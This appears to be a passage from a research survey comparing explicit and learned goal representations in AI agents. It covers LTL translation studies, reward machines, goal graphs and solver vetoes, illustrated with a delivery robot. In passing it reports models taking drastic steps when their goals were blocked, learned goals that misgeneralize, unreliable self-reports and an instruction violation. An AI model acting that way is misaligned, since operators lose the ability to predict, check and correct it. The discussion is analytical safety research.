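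Each d is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on that attribute. The weights predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, so the models' priorities were fairly stable. But the attribute a model named as having mattered most was the one with the largest calculated influence only 61% of the time. Either the models can't reliably report what drives their choices, or the formula sometimes identifies the wrong attribute, which is especially likely when two have nearly equal influence.

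Persistence would be better evidence of a goal. The cat that wanted food found another route when a human moved the chair. Researchers could similarly block an agent's usual way of protecting privacy and see whether it looks for another. Anthropic's experiments came close to this test, because the models took drastic steps when ordinary ways of serving their goal seemed unavailable. But Anthropic had written that goal into the system prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model would be as persistent about a value that researchers had only inferred from its choices.

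## Explicit and learned goal representations compared

When nobody has written down an agent's priorities, researchers have to infer them from its choices. An operator can make this unnecessary by stating the agent's goals, but the agent then has only the goals the operator thought of. This trade-off is easiest to see by comparing two versions of the same robot, one with explicit goals and one with learned goals.

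### One robot, built twice

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in OfficeWorld, a 9 × 12 grid that represents an office building. In one task, the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, and it fails if it steps on a decoration.

An engineer could build a robot for this task by stating three goals: ◇(coffee delivered), ◇(mail delivered) and □¬(touching a decoration). A planner then looks for a route. The robot is on one of 108 squares, and the coffee and mail are each uncollected, carried or delivered, so the planner has at most 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 situations to consider.

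The engineer could instead train a neural network by trial and error. In Veronese's set-up, a run that completes the task earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and any other run earns 0. Training produces a policy that picks the next move in each situation and contains no list of goals.

Suppose the robot works in a real building, where it could push past a decoration, and someone puts a large potted plant in the only doorway to the mail room. The planner checks every situation the robot can reach without touching a decoration and finds none in which the robot has the mail. It reports that delivering the mail conflicts with avoiding decorations, and the operator can move the plant. During the trained robot's training, stepping on a decoration and never delivering the mail both earned 0, so training did not favor one failure over the other. That robot may knock the plant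 over or circle in the corridor, without reporting a conflict.

### Proof and coverage

The planner's report proves that the goals conflict, but only on the planner's map. If the mail room has a back door that the map omits, the goals do not conflict.

Engineers can also prove properties of a learned policy if the environment is small and fully specified. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that prompts a language model for an action in one state, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. A model checker then tests a safety property on those states. The method requires a deterministic policy that doesn't use memory of earlier steps.

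Checking a learned policy can prove that goals are compatible but not that they conflict. If the policy delivers both items without touching a decoration, the goals are compatible in that environment. If it fails, a better policy might still succeed.

Learned representations do better on goals that nobody wrote down. The planner's robot will roll through a meeting if that is the shortest route, because none of its three goals covers meetings. Subramani and colleagues point out that developers often learn a reward from people's judgements when a task is hard to define but easy to evaluate, and cite earlier work that trained a simulated robot to do backflips this way. A robot trained on people's ratings could learn to go around meetings without anyone stating the rule. It could also learn goals that nobody wants, much as the model in Arghal's grid kept collecting useless keys.

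### Cost and revision

Writing the three goals takes minutes, but the planner also needs a map and a correct description of every action. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) notes that the effort of eliciting, formalising and maintaining such knowledge was one of the main reasons the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s failed to scale.

Learning replaces that work with experience, and often needs a great deal of it. Veronese and her co-workers note that it needs the most when a task has many subgoals and the reward comes only at the end, as in the delivery task. To reduce the amount needed, they train an agent in a small grid, write down what it learned as approximate logical rules, and use the rules to steer training in a larger grid.

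If the office manager decides that mail must arrive before coffee, the engineer can add one formula to the stated goals, (¬coffee delivered) U (mail delivered), and run the planner again. With a learned policy, the engineer has to train it further and then test whether it still avoids decorations.

However, stated goals don't update themselves. Leung, Shen and Ye rate the adaptability of symbolic representations as low to medium, of fine-tuned networks as low, and of templates built from an agent's own experience as high. These ratings are expectations rather than measurements, but the ordering is plausible. After a week, the robot with the templates would have learned that the lift is always full at nine, while the planner would keep using the lift until someone changed the map.

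### Unfamiliar situations

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example of how learned goals can go wrong. An agent is trained to reach doors in a maze, and every door it sees in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so no one can tell from its training score which goal it has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the objects.

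Suppose the same thing happened to the delivery robot because all the mail trays in training were red. Its goal conflicts would then differ from those the engineer expects. With the plant in the doorway and a red recycling box in the corridor, the robot would have no conflict, because it could bring the box to the office without touching a decoration.

A delivery robot with the explicit goal "mail delivered" still needs a camera and a classifier to identify the mail. If the classifier has learned to treat any red object as mail, the planner will plan to deliver red recycling, even if the planner itself works correctly. Explicit rules can also be too narrow. A rule to avoid decorations doesn't cover a ladder, but a network trained in many cluttered buildings might avoid one.

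### Whether the goal drives the behaviour

The planner's goals drive its behaviour by construction, because it searches only for plans that satisfy them. In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Hubinger and colleagues consider whether a trained network works in a similar way. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A trained network might be an optimizer, or it might only have habits that worked in training.

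An objective is "explicit" here if the network's computation uses it, even if no person can find or read it. Such an objective would still be a learned goal representation. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which is the one a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. They assumed that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. Some later definitions of goal-directedness, such as MacDermott's, consider only behaviour.

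A goal in a prompt is explicit to human readers, but not necessarily to the agent. If the robot runs on a language model, its prompt might read "deliver the coffee and the mail, and don't touch the decorations", which anyone can see contains three goals. The network receives this sentence as input, along with camera descriptions and earlier messages, and its weights turn all of it into a next action. Winikoff's interpreter checks a goal's success condition, but no line of code here compares the outcome with the prompt. The network may represent the goals internally and act on them, but the prompt doesn't guarantee this. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, could recognise that a request for French conflicted with its English-only instruction and still answer in French.

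The rules that Veronese and her co-workers use are readable too, but by design they lose influence as training goes on, since they may be wrong. An operator who reads them therefore can't be sure what the finished robot will do.

### Translating language into temporal logic

Hybrid designs are meant to combine the readability of stated goals with the flexibility of learned models. The most direct approach is to have a language model translate goals written in ordinary sentences into linear temporal logic (LTL), so that a satisfiability checker can test them for contradictions.

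Four recent studies measured how often the translation is correct. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 varied requirements to six general-purpose models, five times each. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, used requirements from two aerospace systems. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator on more than 200,000 examples from 13 domains. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, used models small enough to run on a company's own computers.

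| Study | System | Formulas with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six models, one attempt | 63% (GPT-5 mini) to 83% (GPT-5.2) |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o alone | 44% (49 of 112) |
| Ma and colleagues | Language model plus fixed translation rules | 88.4% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Trained translator with automatic checks | 28% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with retrieved examples, hard test set | 50%, or 75% if the examples included similar sentences |

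The studies marked answers differently, so the rows in the table aren't a ranking. Quansah and Bonnah required each formula to be logically equivalent to one reference answer, whereas Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that a person judged to fit the sentence. The best current models would probably do better than those listed.

Even 83% accuracy is low for detecting conflicts, because the check depends on every formula involved. If the errors were independent, a translator with that accuracy would translate all ten of a robot's goals correctly about 16% of the time.

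Ma and colleagues' system works better than GPT-4o alone because it splits the job between a language model and fixed rules. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic conditions in the requirements but often combined them wrongly. In the new system, the model only breaks each sentence into a tree of conditions, their relations and the circumstances in which they apply. Fixed rules then turn the tree into LTL, so the output is always grammatical.

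Grammatical formulas can still have the wrong meaning. In one requirement, a navigation system "will" produce one of four outputs once it is in a certain mode. GPT-4o's formula required the output immediately, while the correct one allowed some delay. For the delivery robot, the same mistake would turn "when mail arrives, it will be delivered" into □(mail arrives → mail delivered), without the ◇ that allows a delay. No robot can deliver mail the instant it arrives, so the planner would report a conflict that doesn't exist.

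Other mistakes hide real conflicts. Newcomb and Ochoa's models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, which they got right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it otherwise. If the robot may use the lift except during a fire alarm, the same mistake produces □(no alarm → lift allowed). This formula doesn't forbid using the lift during an alarm, so the checker finds no conflict with a delivery to the third floor.

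The models also tended to create separate conditions for opposites, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". A checker treats these as unrelated unless someone adds a rule that they exclude each other. Without that rule, it would find no conflict between a goal to keep a door always open and a goal to keep it always closed.

Automatic checks catch few of these errors. In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, 86% of the formulas were satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that some sequences of states make them true and others make them false. Only 28% matched the reference, so more than half of the formulas passed the checks but did not match the reference. Without training that used these checks, the share of matching formulas fell by over 30% in relative terms. But the reward had no term for meaning, so any satisfiable, non-trivial formula that needed no repair received the full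 reward.

A checker may also find a contradiction for the wrong reason. Andresel and colleagues tried three requirements that really do conflict:

- every request must be granted
- requests will not be granted
- some request will be made

The system translated these correctly and reported the conflict. When the second requirement was reworded as "no request shall be granted", the system translated it as "no request is ever made". That mistranslation contradicts the third requirement by itself, so an engineer explaining the conflict would leave out the first. When the wording was "requests are never granted", one version of the system joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", and the conflict disappeared.

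The system shows the conflicting formulas to the engineer, but it also sends them back to the language model, which tries to resolve the inconsistency. Sending them back is sensible if the translation was wrong, but if the goals really conflict, a model told to remove contradictions may do so by mistranslating a goal.

A safer use of the checker is to compare two formalisations. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a program that uses the solver Z3 to look for a sequence of tool calls, up to a fixed length, on which two formalisations disagree. An engineer can then inspect that sequence. If both formalisations contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

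### Reward machines

A reward machine describes a task as a small automaton and gives rewards as the agent moves through it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) defines one as a set of states U, a set of conditions P, a rule δ for the next state, a rule R for the reward at each change of state, a starting state and an accepting state. A labelling function determines which conditions in P are true from what the agent observes.

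The delivery task needs six states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing collected | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Nothing collected | Reaches the mail | Has mail | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the mail | Has both | 0 |
| Has mail | Reaches the coffee | Has both | 0 |
| Has both | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Any unfinished state | Touches a decoration | Failed | 0 |

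The robot earns a reward for reaching the office only if it has both items. A reward based only on the robot's current square couldn't express this condition, but the machine can because its state records what the robot has collected. The task is explicit because anyone can read it in the machine's table, but the policy the robot learns from these rewards is not.

Reward machines can express any task that can be written in a version of linear temporal logic (LTL) for finite runs, according to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025). Subramani and colleagues prove that, for runs that never end, reward machines and LTL can each express some tasks that the other can't.

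Language models can now write reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes a system that turns a task description into a reward machine and gives the policy a numerical summary of the text describing the machine's current state. The agent can then reuse a skill in another task with a similar step.

A program can check whether any sequence of events leads from the starting state to the accepting state. This check finds contradictions within the task, but it can't detect the plant in the doorway because the machine contains no map. The trained robot would never reach "has both", and a low reward would be the only sign of the conflict.

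Conflicts can also be left out when the machine is built. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model splits each task into independent subtasks, writes a machine for each and combines them. Treating the subtasks as independent is risky when one can undo another, as happened with Tate's blocks. The system also uses a vision model to label events, and treats those labels as noisy. If the vision model mistakes a potted plant for furniture, the machine never enters "failed", and the robot can learn to push plants aside to get the mail.

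### Goal graphs

A goal graph stores what has to happen before each goal can be achieved. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, built one for the game Minecraft from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) processed the text in pieces and extracted goals, such as "craft planks", along with the tools and materials each one requires and what it produces. A program then merged duplicates and linked two goals whenever one produces what the other requires. The graph had 703 goals and 1,653 links.

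When the agent gets a task, the program finds the matching goal and follows the links down to basic steps such as chopping a tree, adding up the tools and materials along the way. A language model then writes a plan from the result. The researchers tested this on 66 tasks, with 30 runs each. They compared it with a model given no added information, a general knowledge graph built from the same text, and a graph built from the recipes alone. The table gives success rates for four groups of tasks, from easier to harder.

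| Tasks | Llama 3.2, best other method | Llama 3.2, goal graph | Gemma 3, best other method | Gemma 3, goal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 57.4% | 80.0% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Iron | 54.4% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 66.0% |
| Gold | 7.5% | 72.3% | 5.3% | 72.2% |
| Diamond | 0% | 66.1% | 11.5% | 31.7% |

The goal graph helped most on tasks with many steps. When the other agents failed to make a diamond axe, it was often because they had miscounted the sticks they needed or had tried to smelt a diamond.

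A second experiment suggests that the counting mattered more than the graph's structure. Each of three models wrote a workable plan for at least 95% of the tasks when given only the list of materials, but for no more than 37% without it. Adding the tree of goals to the list helped Llama slightly but reduced Gemma's score from 95% to 83%. The researchers graded these plans against the goal graph, so a plan that repeated an error in the graph would have been marked correct.

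The graph was fairly robust to messier sources. When the researchers rewrote the recipes as ordinary prose before extracting the goals, the share of workable plans fell by three percentage points for two models and from 83% to 66% for Gemma. The graph extracted from the prose left out some requirements that the text only implied, such as fuel for smelting, and got some quantities wrong.

The graph's main weakness for detecting conflicts is that its links record what a goal needs but not what it prevents. Every test gave the agent one task and an empty inventory, so the experiment doesn't show how the graph would handle two goals that need the same three diamonds. The program also retrieves only one recipe for each goal, so the agent may see a conflict that a different recipe would avoid. A goal-plan tree with summaries handles both problems better, though its summaries leave out timing.

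Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) call the most dangerous runtime failure "silent goal misclassification". The language model classifies each goal in the graph as achieved or not, and it may be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot visits the mail room, finds an empty tray and marks "mail collected" as done. The log then shows every step completed in the right order, so an auditor sees no problem. Leung, Shen and Ye recommend requiring observed evidence for important goals, such as a reading from a weight sensor in the tray. They also state that these graphs have been tested only in Minecraft, and that their examples from medicine and manufacturing are illustrations.

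### Letting a solver veto or repair a proposal

Some designs leave the learned component in charge of proposing actions and give a separate program the power to stop them. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, apply this to language-model agents that call tools, such as an airline's booking system. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns the airline's written policy into logical rules, and people correct them by hand. One rule requires the agent to check that no flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation.
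2. Given a customer's request, the agent writes a plan as a flowchart with conditions on its branches.
3. A verifier checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the agent revises the plan.
4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call again and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent uses the plan to find another way forward.

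On 207 tasks with four language models, the agents followed the rules in every run, compared with at most 93% of runs for other methods. They also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. The perfect compliance is less informative than the higher completion rate, because a monitor that blocks every violation guarantees compliance. A higher completion rate is harder to achieve by blocking actions, so it supports the claim that the plan helps agents recover.

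Conflicts can still enter through the rules. The people who correct the rules make sure that each enforceable clause of the policy has one, but He et al. don't describe a separate check that the rules are compatible with one another. If one rule requires a refund before any cancellation and another requires a cancellation before any refund, no plan that includes either will pass. After a fixed number of attempts, the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan, and the monitor blocks it. This prevents an improper refund, but the customer may never find out that the policy contradicts itself. Searching the rules for minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) before deployment would catch such contradictions.

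A solver can also repair a proposal. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) describes a simulated online shop in which GPT-4o proposes weekly prices and advertising budgets. A rule engine moves any forbidden proposal to the nearest permitted value, so a 60% price rise becomes 50%. A model checker examined more than 174 million states and found no rule violations. But it tried only four price changes and six advertising budgets, so it didn't quite prove Akarlar's claim that the rules hold for every possible proposal.

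The repair code also contains an undeclared priority. One rule caps the price at $150, and another requires it to be at least 10% above cost. If the cost rose to $140, the minimum would be $154, and no price would satisfy both rules. The code applies the cap first and the minimum second, so it would charge $154 without reporting a conflict. A veto would at least have stopped the shop's pricing, and someone would have noticed.

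The full system, which also predicts the effects of each price, made more money than GPT-4o alone. This is weak evidence for the design because the prompts also differed. The full system was instructed to pursue both profit and customer trust, while GPT-4o alone was steered towards either sales volume or profit margin.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, go further and never let a learned model make the final decision. In their company's engineering software, learned models propose settings, a rule engine rejects any that break a hard limit, and a validated physics simulation confirms the result. For simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share that converged on a solution rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 attempts. The physics simulation tests each proposal independently. An office has no equivalent test for "don't annoy people in meetings", so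 a conflict with that goal would pass every check.

### The case for each side

The example of the plant in the doorway supports the case for explicit goals. The planner finds the conflict before the robot moves, identifies the two goals involved, and can show that no other route exists. If the operator changes a goal, the planner can repeat the check. No current method does all of this for a learned policy, because researchers can't yet reliably infer a network's goals from its activations or behaviour. Language models' outputs also often omit conflicts that the models can detect.

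One argument for learned goals is that engineers will not list everything that matters to an agent in a building, such as meetings, wet floors and people carrying ladders. A proof that three goals are compatible is of little use if a fourth was left out. Formal methods also need a model of the world that somebody has to build and keep up to date, whereas a learned system can improve from experience.

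Stated and learned goals each have a strong case because they suit different conflicts. Stated goals are better for a short list of things that must never happen, where an engineer can define the terms and test the sensors, while learned goals are better for the many small considerations that are easy to recognise but hard to define. Hybrid systems divide goals this way, but they can miss a conflict between a stated goal and a learned one. If the robot's stated goal is to deliver the mail, but it has learned to stay out of meetings and the only route to the mail runs through one, the planner finds no conflict and the robot may never deliver the mail.

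More capable models may make explicit structure unnecessary. A model wouldn't need a graph if it could keep track of every prerequisite, or a solver if it reliably noticed conflicts. The evidence against this is partly out of date. Leung, Shen and Ye rely on studies from 2023 to show that language models plan badly, and the Minecraft experiments used models that are small by current standards. The large gains from goal graphs may shrink or disappear with a stronger model.

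Their other reply is more convincing. A longer context window lets a model read more but doesn't make it obey constraints, and checking a chain of reasoning is a different ability from producing one. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, similarly argue that complex tasks need independent verification and a lasting record of progress, which even a highly capable agent can't provide alone. Grosvenor and colleagues add that a model judging its own work misses the same things it missed while doing it. They sell a system built on this principle, but the point doesn't depend on their results.

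More capable agents need explicit goals less for planning, but such goals are still mostly as useful for checking what the agents do. Explicit goals also become easier to produce, since a better model can write the formulas and draw the graph. But if the same model translates the operator's wishes into explicit goals, plans the delivery and judges the outcome, it can repeat a misunderstanding of those wishes at all three stages, so someone who knows what the operator meant still has to read the translation.
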